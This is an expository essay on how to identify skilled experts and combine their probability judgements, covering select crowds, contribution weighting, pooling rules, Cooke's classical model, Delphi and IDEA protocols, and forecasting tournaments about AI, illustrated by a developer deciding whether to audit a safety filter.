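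Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, tested this using fantasy soccer, a game in which people ("managers") pick real players for an imaginary team and score points when those players do well. About 2.5 million managers took part in the 2012/13 season. The number of earlier seasons a manager had played and their average rank in those seasons explained 23 percent of the variance in scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.48. A manager whose predicted score was two standard deviations above the average prediction would therefore typically finish about one standard deviation above the average score. Skill in this game lasts from year to year, although luck and other factors account for most of the differences within a season.

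Goldstein and colleagues used past results to pick small crowds, whose combined choices beat those of the larger crowd. They also found that many managers would have done better by copying one manager with a good record than they did on their own. This is evidence for deference, but it doesn't show that copying one manager beats combining the choices of several good managers.

The economist Robin Hanson made a more general case for skill in *Wanted: Elite Crowds* (2012), after more than a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. His team had thousands of participants, but a few dozen of them provided most of the value. Hanson concluded that the best way to get good crowd wisdom is to have a good crowd, and conceded that its members might not be the people one would have picked from their résumés. He therefore argues for finding the best people through their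 results and combining their judgements, rather than deferring to one of them.

Scoring forecasters at all may matter more than how they are scored. In some forecasting systems people state probabilities, and in others they trade in a market where the price serves as the forecast. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found the two equally effective at identifying elite forecasters, and recommended that managers identify such people and use them in small, select crowds.

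### How long must a track record be?

Even when one expert is clearly better than the rest, someone else often has the better record over a short run of questions. Suppose 20 experts answer a series of unrelated yes-or-no questions. One of them is right 80 percent of the time and the other 19 are right 60 percent of the time. If the developer picks the expert with the most correct answers after ten questions, breaking ties at random, it will find the best expert only 31 percent of the time, because at least one of the 19 weaker experts has usually been lucky. After 50 questions, the figure is 86 percent.

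Finding a group that probably contains the best expert is much easier than identifying the best expert. If the developer keeps the five experts with the best records after ten questions, the best expert will be among them 74 percent of the time.

In a 1984 experiment, Frederick Miner found that members of problem-solving groups could tell who was among the better members but could not reliably identify the best one.

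### The select crowd

*The wisdom of select crowds*, by Albert Mannes, Soll and Larrick, turns this into a strategy of ranking the judges by some sign of ability, such as the accuracy of their recent judgements, and taking a simple average of the top few. The three researchers tested it in simulations and on 90 existing data sets from laboratory estimation tasks and the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey of professional economic forecasters. Relying on the top-ranked judge and averaging the whole panel each did well in some settings and badly in others. The average of the top five was accurate across a wide range of settings.

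The ranking of economists used each forecaster's accuracy over the previous five quarters. Soll told the Fuqua School of Business that the ten best judges were more accurate than the whole crowd, and that accuracy fell as more forecasters joined them. *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) reports that crowds of roughly 5 to 13 did best, and Mannes and colleagues suggested "take the top five" as a rule of thumb.

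Five experts can be enough. Suppose, for example, that every pair of experts has an error correlation of 0.3. The average of 40 ordinary experts, each with a standard deviation of 20, has a variance of 127. An outstanding expert with a standard deviation of 12 has a variance of 144. The average of five good experts, each with a standard deviation of 15, has a variance of 99, which is lower than both. It would still be lower than that of the panel of 40 if each of the five had a standard deviation of 16.9, so it is enough to pick people who are moderately better than the rest.

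Leaving out the other 35 makes little difference because most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few people. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2026) finds that adding economic forecasters beyond the first five to ten brings little further gain.

Olsson and Loveday tried several ways of selecting a small crowd from a larger panel of forecasters, using forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment in the United States and the euro area between 1999 and 2013. When they ranked forecasters by their accuracy over the previous four quarters, the selected crowd's squared error was on average 16 percent lower than the whole panel's, and the crowd beat the panel in 87 percent of the comparisons. Ranking forecasters by their whole history gave no gain on average. This suggests that skill at economic forecasting can be temporary, and that a long record can mislead if much of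 it is old.

The researchers also used past results to set how many people their ranking method included. The number was usually two or three, which they thought too few. A different method started with the whole panel and removed one person at a time, as long as doing so lowered the remaining group's past error. It kept about ten people on average, and its squared error was 26 percent below the whole panel's.

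### What does each person add?

A ranking by individual accuracy ignores whether a person knows anything the others don't. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead measure each person's contribution, which is the difference between the crowd's score with that person and its score without them, averaged over past questions:

Cⱼ = (1/Nⱼ) Σ(Sᵢ − Sᵢ⁻ʲ).

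Here Nⱼ is the number of questions person j answered, Sᵢ is the crowd's score on question i, and Sᵢ⁻ʲ is the score the crowd would have had without person j. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a forecast of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question always scores 75.

For example, suppose three people give an event a 90, 60 and 30 percent chance, and it happens. Their average is 60 percent, which scores 84. Without the first person, the average would have been 45 percent and the score about 70, so the first person contributed about 14 points. Without the third person, the score would have been about 94, so the third person lowered it by about 10 points. The second person contributed zero points, because the average would have been 60 percent without them too.

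Budescu and Chen applied this to forecasts that 1,233 volunteers had made on a public website about 104 events in politics, business and other fields. They calculated weights for the 420 volunteers who had forecast at least ten events, 220 of whom had positive contributions.

| How the forecasts were combined | Average score |
|---|---|
| 220 positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.3 |
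| 220 positive contributors, weighted equally | 86.5 |
| All 420, weighted equally | 83.7 |
| 220 best individual scorers, weighted by score | 80.1 |
| All 420, weighted by individual score | 77.4 |

A person makes a large contribution to the crowd's forecast by being right when most of the crowd is wrong. Weighting people by contribution closed about 28 percent of the gap between the simple average and a perfect score, mostly by dropping those who had made the crowd worse. Weighting people by their own past scores did worse than weighting everyone equally. Budescu and Chen had expected individual scores to be a poor guide because the forecasts were highly correlated, so nearly everybody did well on some events and badly on others. The volunteers also chose which events to forecast, so a high score could simply mean that somebody had chosen easy ones.

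In that comparison, the weights for each event came from all the other events, including later ones. Budescu and Chen therefore ran a stricter test on 90 new events, calculating the weights only from events that had already been resolved. The weighted crowd scored 87.9 against 83.6 for the simple average and did better on 71 of the 90 events. But on economic events it scored 78.6 against the simple average's 83.7.

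They also studied professional forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank. On inflation, the simple average scored 57.9, barely above the 57.2 for giving every range of outcomes the same probability. An equal average of the six people with the best past contributions scored 62.6. Six was the best group size in hindsight, so that score somewhat overstates what a user could have expected. Using only the top one or two contributors did worse than the simple average.

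On economic growth, neither the simple average nor the weighted one beat equal probabilities. The forecasters showed little skill on growth, so no method of selecting among them could have helped much. Being good at forecasting one subject also didn't reliably mean being good at the other. Only 27 percent of the forecasters made a positive contribution on both inflation and growth, while 41 percent did so on only one. If inflation and growth call for such different skills, a developer should be cautious about assuming that somebody with an excellent record of breaking filters is also the best judge of whether an audit would find the fault.

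Individual accuracy can still be useful. Budescu and Chen write that if one had to choose a single expert, they could think of no better guide than that person's own past performance.

### Which other cues predict accuracy?

Often there is no track record, so people judge experts by reputation, credentials or manner. *Expert Status and Performance*, a 2011 study by Mark Burgman and colleagues, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed on who ranked highest, but their ranking was a poor guide to who did best. If a developer asked several scientists to name the leading expert, they might therefore all name the same person, and that person might not be the most accurate.

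In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort at a simple task. Citations, academic rank, field and experience with the setting did not predict who was accurate. The average forecast was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual ones. As a group, the academics made smaller errors than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives by effectiveness. Credentials may therefore help in choosing a panel, even if they help little in choosing which member to follow.

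Among the volunteers in Budescu and Chen's study, contributions correlated only weakly with education, forecasting experience, time spent reading the news and self-rated knowledge.

The evidence on confidence is mixed, and confidence seems to be a weak cue to accuracy at best. Hanson reports that contributions made with more confidence improved the tournament's forecasts more, and DellaVigna and Pope found that confidence predicted accuracy to some extent, especially among non-experts. But in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, a crowd shown the three most confident earlier answers before giving its own did about as well as a crowd shown none. If the confident answers had been much more accurate than the rest, they would probably have helped more, unless participants ignored them.

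Talkativeness is a poor sign of expertise, but Glenn Littlepage and colleagues found in 1995 that people in problem-solving groups tend to treat it as one. In a meeting about whether to commission an audit, the person who speaks most may therefore get more influence than their knowledge justifies.

Effort looks more promising. In Hanson's account, the contributions that most improved accuracy also tended to be recent and to come from frequent contributors. DellaVigna and Pope found that effort, and accuracy on some of the forecasts, helped identify non-experts who predicted the remaining results unusually well. Past accuracy still has the best support as a cue, provided the record is long enough, fairly recent and about similar questions.

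### How can a layperson choose between two experts?

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a harder case, in which two experts disagree and the person choosing between them doesn't know enough to judge their technical arguments. He lists five kinds of evidence that person could still use: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified assessors think of them, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

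Suppose one expert tells a company's board that a filter is safe and another says it is not. The board can't check either analysis, but it can notice if one expert answers every objection while the other keeps repeating the original claim. Goldman regards this as real but indirect evidence of who knows more. But it is easy to fake, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound fluent without knowing much.

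The number of supporters on each side counts only if they think for themselves to some degree. Goldman's argument uses the same rule of odds as a weighted vote. The rule depends on how many times more likely an expert is to call the filter unsafe if it is unsafe than if it is safe.

Suppose a follower repeats everything the first expert says. The follower is certain to agree with the expert whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even with a hundred such followers. A supporter's agreement counts as evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the expert when the expert is right than when the expert is wrong. They don't need to be fully independent to meet this condition.

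Qualified assessors include the people who award degrees and professional certificates. Burgman's results are a reason not to rely too heavily on these assessors, since even experts in the same field were poor at ranking one another. Evidence of an expert's interests may give the board reason to discount that expert, for example if their employer profits from an early release, but it can't show that the other expert is right.

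Goldman thinks past track records may be the layperson's best evidence. He argues that people who can't judge an expert's present claims may still be able to judge the old ones, because a claim that is beyond a layperson at one time can be easy to check later. Few people can calculate when the next solar eclipse will happen, but when the day comes, anyone in the right place can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right.

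A board can check some claims about safety practices without understanding the methods behind them. For example, a specialist who says that a safety filter can be beaten can produce a request that gets past it. After several such demonstrations, the board has good reason to trust the specialist about that kind of filter. But if the specialist then says that the filter is safe against every attack, no single demonstration can prove it. Experts who forecast rare catastrophes build up hardly any track record at all.

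## How should the judgements of several experts be combined?

Suppose a developer asks five experts how likely a new model is to cause a serious incident within a year, and none of them has much of a track record. They answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 40 percent. The mean is 11.6 percent, and the median, or middle answer, is 5 percent. The developer could also convert the probabilities to odds, multiply the five odds and take the fifth root. This gives the *geometric mean of odds*, which here corresponds to a probability of about 5.7 percent.

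The choice of average can change the decision. If an incident would cost $1 billion and an audit would halve the risk, the audit is worth $58 million using the mean, about $28 million using the geometric mean, and $25 million using the median. An audit that costs $40 million is therefore worth buying only if the developer uses the mean.

### What each average assumes

The mean is correct if exactly one of the experts has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that expert. The risk then has a one-in-five chance of being 40 percent, and that possibility alone contributes 8 of the mean's 11.6 percentage points.

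The median does not depend on how far away the extreme answers are. It would still be 5 percent if the most worried expert said 80 percent instead of 40. This protects the developer against a careless answer, but it also loses whatever a lone expert knows that the others don't.

The geometric mean of odds is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, 0.01 percent is about as far below 1 percent as 1 percent is below 50 percent, so very small probabilities have a large effect. If the least worried expert said 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the geometric mean would fall from 5.7 to 2.3 percent, while the arithmetic mean would fall only from 11.6 to 11.4 percent. This large effect makes sense if an expert who says 0.01 percent has much stronger evidence than one who says 1 percent, but not if that expert is just overconfident.

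The geometric mean handles new evidence more consistently than the arithmetic mean. Suppose all five experts agree that a test result is three times as likely if the model will cause an incident as if it won't, so each triples their odds. The geometric mean rises to 15.3 percent whether the developer pools the probabilities before or after the update. The arithmetic mean gives 28.2 percent if the developer pools first and 22.8 percent if the experts update first.

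The mean is more consistent than the geometric mean of odds when a risk has several parts. Suppose one expert gives a 1 percent chance of an accident and a 9 percent chance of an attack, a second expert gives the reverse, and the two events can't both happen. Both experts put the total risk at 10 percent. The mean is 5 percent for each event, which adds up to 10 percent, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.1 percent for each, which adds up to only about 6.1 percent.

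### The dispute over catastrophic risks

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears from one expert that an event has a 10 percent chance and from another that it has a 1 percent chance, and has no idea which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability of the event is the arithmetic mean, 5.5 percent, rather than the geometric mean, 3.2 percent, which the essay describes as a popular answer.

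People who prefer the geometric mean for catastrophic risks object that a single alarmed expert can dominate the arithmetic mean. If one of ten experts says 50 percent, the arithmetic mean is at least 5 percent, even if the other nine say one in a million. But a single dismissive expert can distort the geometric mean even more, because one answer of exactly zero makes it zero whatever the others say.

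*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports that averaging log odds beat other simple methods in earlier research on experts' probabilities. This is weak evidence for rare disasters, though, because the usual accuracy scores barely penalise large relative errors in small probabilities. If the true risk were 11.6 percent, a forecast of 5.7 percent would have an expected Brier score only 0.0035 worse than a forecast of the true risk, but it would halve the estimated value of the audit.

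The best way to combine the experts' judgements depends partly on why they disagree. If they share a theory of how an incident would happen but read the evidence slightly differently, their errors may well be symmetrical in log odds, which favours the geometric mean. If they disagree about whether a model could cause such an incident at all, at most one side is right, which favours the arithmetic mean. Disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI are often of the second kind, so the arithmetic mean seems the better default when the developer is comparing expected costs.

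A developer can also keep the experts' answers separate instead of reducing them to one number. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of pooling rules, includes imprecise probabilities, which represent a group's opinion as a set of probabilities. In this example, the audit is worth its price if the risk is above 8 percent. Two of the experts put the risk above 8 percent and three put it below, so the developer would learn more from asking them why they differ than from averaging their answers.

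### When to make a pooled probability more extreme

An average of probabilities can be too cautious. Suppose three experts start by thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a filter is unsafe, and each then finds a piece of evidence that the others don't have. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so each expert says 70 percent, and the average is also 70 percent. But somebody who had all three pieces would multiply the odds by 7/3 three times and arrive at 93 percent.

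*Extremising* corrects for this by moving a pooled probability away from 50 percent, for instance by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. The right power here is 3, because all the evidence is private. If the three experts had read the same report, the right power would be 1, and extremising would make the panel overconfident. Experts on most panels share some information, so the right power is in between.

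Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues compared 21 ways of combining probabilities on three data sets. One contained 25 people's judgements of whether 25 social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The other two contained forecasts by two teams in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. In every data set, an extremised mean did best on at least three of the four measures of quality. The plain mean was among the worst methods on at least two, and the median also did poorly, perhaps because some of the outliers had useful information. But the differences were small, with the best and worst average Brier scores at most 0.04 apart in each data set.

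The researchers chose how strongly to extremise after seeing the outcomes, which a forecaster can't do. Their data also suited the method, because the plain mean was on the correct side of 50 percent more than 84 percent of the time. Hanea and colleagues warn that extremising does badly when the average is often on the wrong side.

Extremising can be dangerous with rare events. Suppose an incident normally has a 1 percent chance, and three experts with separate private evidence have each raised their estimate to 5 percent. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by about 5.2, so their combined evidence implies a probability of about 59 percent. Extremising away from 50 percent would instead push the answer below 5 percent. The estimate should move away from the starting probability, but Hanea and colleagues note that people often don't know the starting probability.

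The strength of the adjustment also matters. The formula that Hanea and colleagues fitted to the judgements about social science raises a probability of 60 percent to 77 percent, which seems reasonable. But it would reduce the five experts' mean of 11.6 percent to about 0.03 percent, or roughly 1 in 4,000. A developer that copied the best-performing method from this comparison would dismiss a risk that two of its five experts put at 10 percent or more.

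### Cooke's classical model

If experts can answer test questions first, the developer can weight their judgements by how well they did. The best-known method is the *classical model*, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes a method in which each expert answers about ten test questions as well as the questions of interest. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high value that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

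The *calibration score* measures whether the truth falls where the expert said it would. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values over many questions. If pₖ stands for these expected shares, sₖ for the shares actually found and M for the number of test questions, the analyst calculates

D = 2M Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

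D is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. With ten questions, the best possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when the four intervals, from lowest to highest, contain one, four, four and one of the true values. An expert whose intervals contain two, two, three and three scores about 0.014.

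Such overconfidence is common. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed a set of studies with 530 experts, about three quarters of whom would fail a statistical test of calibration at the usual 5 percent level.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges that are of little use to anyone. The *information score* therefore rewards concentrated answers:

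I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

where rₖ is the share of the whole range of possible values that interval k takes up. If the quantity is a percentage, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, while one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14.

The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score to get their weight, and can drop experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. Suppose one expert has a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55. A more confident colleague, whose narrower ranges miss the truth half the time, has 0.014 and 1.14. The first expert gets about 97 percent of the weight, because the colleague's higher information score doesn't make up for the poor calibration.

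The calibration score can be erratic with so few questions. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers to ten questions, except that one got the middle value exactly right on four. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the formula counts an exact hit as falling in the interval below. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between reasonably good scores, but in a two-person panel this difference would give the less accurate expert about twice the weight of the other.

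The method also depends on good test questions. Hanea and Nane prefer questions on the same subject as the real ones, with answers that become known soon after the experts reply. For example, a developer could ask the experts to estimate how often several filters will fail in tests due to finish next month.

### Do the weights help on new questions?

Weights usually score well on the questions used to set them, so Cooke and colleagues set the weights with about 80 percent of each study's test questions and scored the weighted panel on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted panels had a better combined score than equally weighted ones in 42 of 49 studies. In an earlier analysis that included older studies, the weighted panels did better in 54 of 73.

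The weighted panels scored higher because they gave narrower, more informative ranges, although they were slightly worse calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54 for the equally weighted panels. Their combined score was typically 1.6 times as high as that of the equally weighted panels. It was twice as high in studies where the best expert got all the weight, and 1.4 times as high in the others. Deferring to one expert therefore did well in these studies when test questions had identified that expert beforehand.

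In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) found that combining experts' judgements, with either Cooke's weights or equal weights, significantly outperformed relying on the best expert. They compared the three methods on questions that had not been used to score the experts.

Asking experts for ranges may matter more than weighting the experts. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but the average of the experts' middle values was 533. When Cooke and colleagues instead combined the experts' whole distributions and took the middle of the result, they got close to 200, with or without weights. Across 570 questions, averaging the middle values typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as those from combining the distributions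 equally, and 1.65 times as large as those from combining them with Cooke's weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the ranges. The weights were also set using the same questions, which overstates their benefit.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the experts differed in skill. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members a thousand times. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average calibration should have been above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. They estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about one study in five.

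Critics doubt that a few questions can measure such skill well enough. In 2015, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure for weights to be based on them. Cooke replied the same year, in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, that they had ignored extensive public data on experts' past performance.

There are good grounds for their concern. Huang and colleagues give the best weight for the first of two unbiased experts as

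w = (1 − ρk)/(1 + k² − 2ρk),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors and k is the first expert's standard deviation divided by the second's. If the experts are equally good and the correlation is 0.9, each should get half the weight. But if the analyst underestimates the first expert's standard deviation by 10 percent, the formula gives that expert all of the weight. With a 20 percent underestimate, the first expert gets 140 percent and the second gets minus 40.

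Cooke's weights can be unstable too. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using each possible set of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of testing validates the method but not the particular weights a study ends up with.

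The evidence is thinner still for probabilities of single events. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues (2018) applied Cooke's weights to one group of geopolitical forecasters in the intelligence tournament. This group, made up of the previous year's best performers, did somewhat better than the other groups. Weighting its members improved its forecasts slightly more, but the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

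Testing experts on probabilities also takes many more questions than testing them on ranges, because each event either happens or doesn't and so reveals little about the forecaster. A developer could reasonably use Cooke's method to estimate a filter's failure rate, but hardly the chance of a catastrophe. If the experts have only a short track record, the developer can avoid estimating exact weights by averaging the judgements of a select group equally.

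### What discussion adds and what it costs

All of these methods combine answers that experts have already given. Experts can also discuss the question first, and sometimes they need to, as in the earlier example where each of two experts knew only one of a filter's two settings. Discussion can show that two experts have been answering different questions, perhaps because only one of them counted partial answers to dangerous requests as failures.

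But experts who have talked tend to make the same mistakes, so discussion can make every expert more accurate without making the panel more accurate. The earlier panel of ten experts had a variance of 148 at an error correlation of 0.3. If discussion raised the correlation to 0.6 and changed nothing else, the variance would rise to 256. Each expert's standard deviation would have to fall from 20 to about 15 to bring the variance back to 148.

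Jan Lorenz and colleagues showed part of this problem in a 2011 experiment in which 144 students answered the same factual questions several times. Students who saw one another's answers moved closer together and became more confident, but their collective estimates did not become more accurate. In a 2017 experiment, Joshua Becker and colleagues found that groups did become more accurate when everybody had equal influence, because the less accurate members revised their answers more. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

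In the 2018 study, most forecasters who changed their answers after discussion became more accurate. Those who commented more and shared more sources also had better scores. This doesn't prove that discussion helped, since no comparison group answered twice without talking, and keen participants may have been better forecasters anyway. But Hanea and colleagues report that the forecasters' answers were no more dependent on one another after discussion, so at least in these groups, their errors did not become more correlated.

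The forecasters also gave narrower, more confident ranges after discussion, but Hanea and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how narrow a person's ranges were and how accurate they were.

### Free discussion, Delphi and IDEA

In a free discussion, the group talks until it agrees on an answer. This lets experts question one another directly, but it gives extra influence to people who are senior, stubborn or talkative. Nobody can tell afterwards how much each person's view counted.

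The *Delphi method* prevents this by keeping the experts apart. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, a facilitator sends them a summary of the answers, and they answer again, usually for two or more rounds. Researchers used it in 2026 for a study of AI risks. The answers normally converge, but they don't necessarily become more accurate. Hanea and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy is more likely to rise if the experts see one another's reasons as well as their numbers. Written summaries also make it harder to clear up misunderstandings.

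The *IDEA protocol* combines parts of both. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and for a probability it works as follows:

1. Each expert researches the question alone, then privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
2. The experts see everyone's estimates and reasons. A facilitator leads a discussion, in person or online, and asks for arguments on both sides.
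3. Each expert gives a second estimate anonymously.
4. The analyst combines the second estimates by a fixed rule, such as a mean.

The experts never have to agree. An unconvinced expert can keep an unpopular estimate without having to defend it in front of colleagues, and the analyst can report how far apart the final estimates were. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rate emerging issues, sought agreement only on what the terms meant.

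| | Free discussion | Delphi | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts talk directly? | Yes | No | Yes, between estimates |
| Are final answers anonymous? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who or what produces the result? | The group, by agreement | Usually a summary of the last round | A mathematical rule |
| Main weakness | Pressure to conform | Misunderstandings may survive | Experts may still influence one another |

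In IDEA, the analyst chooses how to combine the experts' judgements. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for researchers running trials of rare-disease treatments, says that averaging the experts' low, best and high values is simple and easy to interpret, but that combining their whole distributions may be more accurate. Cooke and colleagues consider averaging the ranges a serious mistake. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, their average is 5 to 6, which neither expert thinks likely.

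### How the nuclear industry organises disagreement

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated how often strong earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the eastern United States, and reached very different results for the same sites. In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) concluded that much of the difference came from how the studies had handled their experts. The committee's procedure is now standard for assessing earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants.

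SSHAC separates jobs that one expert often does at once. Resource experts supply data. Proponents argue for a particular model of how earthquakes occur or how the ground responds. Evaluators must then weigh all the credible models, including rivals to any they proposed themselves. In the more demanding versions, evaluators do this over a series of workshops, where they watch proponents challenge one another. An independent review panel follows the work from the beginning, so it can object while the work can still be changed.

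The evaluators are supposed to represent the whole range of views that an informed expert could defend, rather than settle on the best model. They usually do this with a *logic tree*, in which each branch is a possible model with a weight. Suppose they give 60 percent of the weight to a model in which damaging shaking occurs once in 10,000 years, and 40 percent to one in which it occurs once in 1,000. The weighted average rate is about once in 2,200 years. Nearly nine tenths of that rate comes from the model they consider less likely, so a regulator who saw only the preferred model would miss most of the risk.

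An AI developer could use this division of labour for its audit decision. The specialist would argue that the filter is weak, another expert would argue that it is adequate, and evaluators with no stake in either position would assign the weights. The evaluators would have to record their judgement of the failure rate separately from their judgement of whether an audit would find the fault. Full SSHAC studies can take years and cost millions of dollars, which is easier to justify for a power station than for a model that its developer will replace in a few months.

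### Should AI systems join the panel?

An AI system can answer hundreds of test questions in an afternoon, so a developer can measure its accuracy much faster than a person's. Whether the system should join the panel depends on its accuracy and on whether its errors differ from those of the other members.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems and people on questions about future events. In October 2025, *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, had an average Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best AI model (lower is better). The institute extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range from late 2025 to early 2028. Teams of professional forecasters also beat teams of the best AI systems in tournaments that the forecasting site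 Metaculus held between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Today's models are far stronger than the ones tested, so these results are better evidence of the trend than of whether people or AI systems forecast better now.

AI is already better than people at choosing experiments, by at least one measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave models and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The participants designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. This is a good reason to ask a model which test would reveal most about a filter. It is much weaker evidence that the model can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because catastrophes don't provide the quick feedback that experiments do.

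Adding several models helps less than it might seem, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared the answers of hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

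Suppose each of five models has a standard deviation of 15 and their errors correlate at 0.8. One model has a variance of 225 and the average of all five has a variance of 189, so the other four add very little. But if the models' errors correlate only weakly with people's, adding the models to a human panel can still help. If the correlation between the two averages is 0.3, an equal mix of the five models and the panel of ten experts has a variance of about 109, compared with 148 for the experts alone.

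A panel shouldn't give a separate vote to every model, or to every run of the same model. If 50 such AI forecasts were averaged equally with the ten experts' forecasts, the variance would be about 143, hardly better than without the AI. If the developer instead averaged the AI forecasts first and gave the result half the weight, the variance would be about 107. Shapley and Grofman suggested the same treatment for blocs of voters who tend to err together.

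The order in which estimates are collected and shared also matters. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, found that two earlier AI models became more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but that averaging the human and original AI forecasts was more accurate still. A developer should therefore collect estimates from both the experts and the AI system before showing either the other's answers.

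## How accurate have expert groups been about AI?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and the others were specialists in one of these subjects. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known.

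The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the participants' median forecast was more accurate overall than individual forecasts, by roughly one standard deviation. If individual scores follow a bell curve, that is like moving from the 50th percentile to about the 84th.

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

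But individual forecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median forecast may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it was no better than extending the trend. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, a trend line takes almost no effort to draw, so anyone who convenes a panel should check its forecast against one.

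### Both groups underestimated AI progress

Four of the settled questions were about how well AI systems would do on tests of ability. Three covered MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One did so in July 2025.

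| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the domain experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 percent.

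Taking the median forecast in the tournament improved accuracy across the 38 questions because it removed much of the scatter between people, but it could not correct an error that most of them made in the same direction. Giving the two groups equal weight would have produced an average probability of about 17 percent for the four outcomes, which is worse than the domain experts' own forecasts.

The participants had all worked from much the same public evidence, and they finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The four outcomes are also closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all of them.

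On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but superforecasters had expected 320,000 and domain experts 600,000.

The domain experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology, which may partly explain why the two groups' overall scores were so similar.

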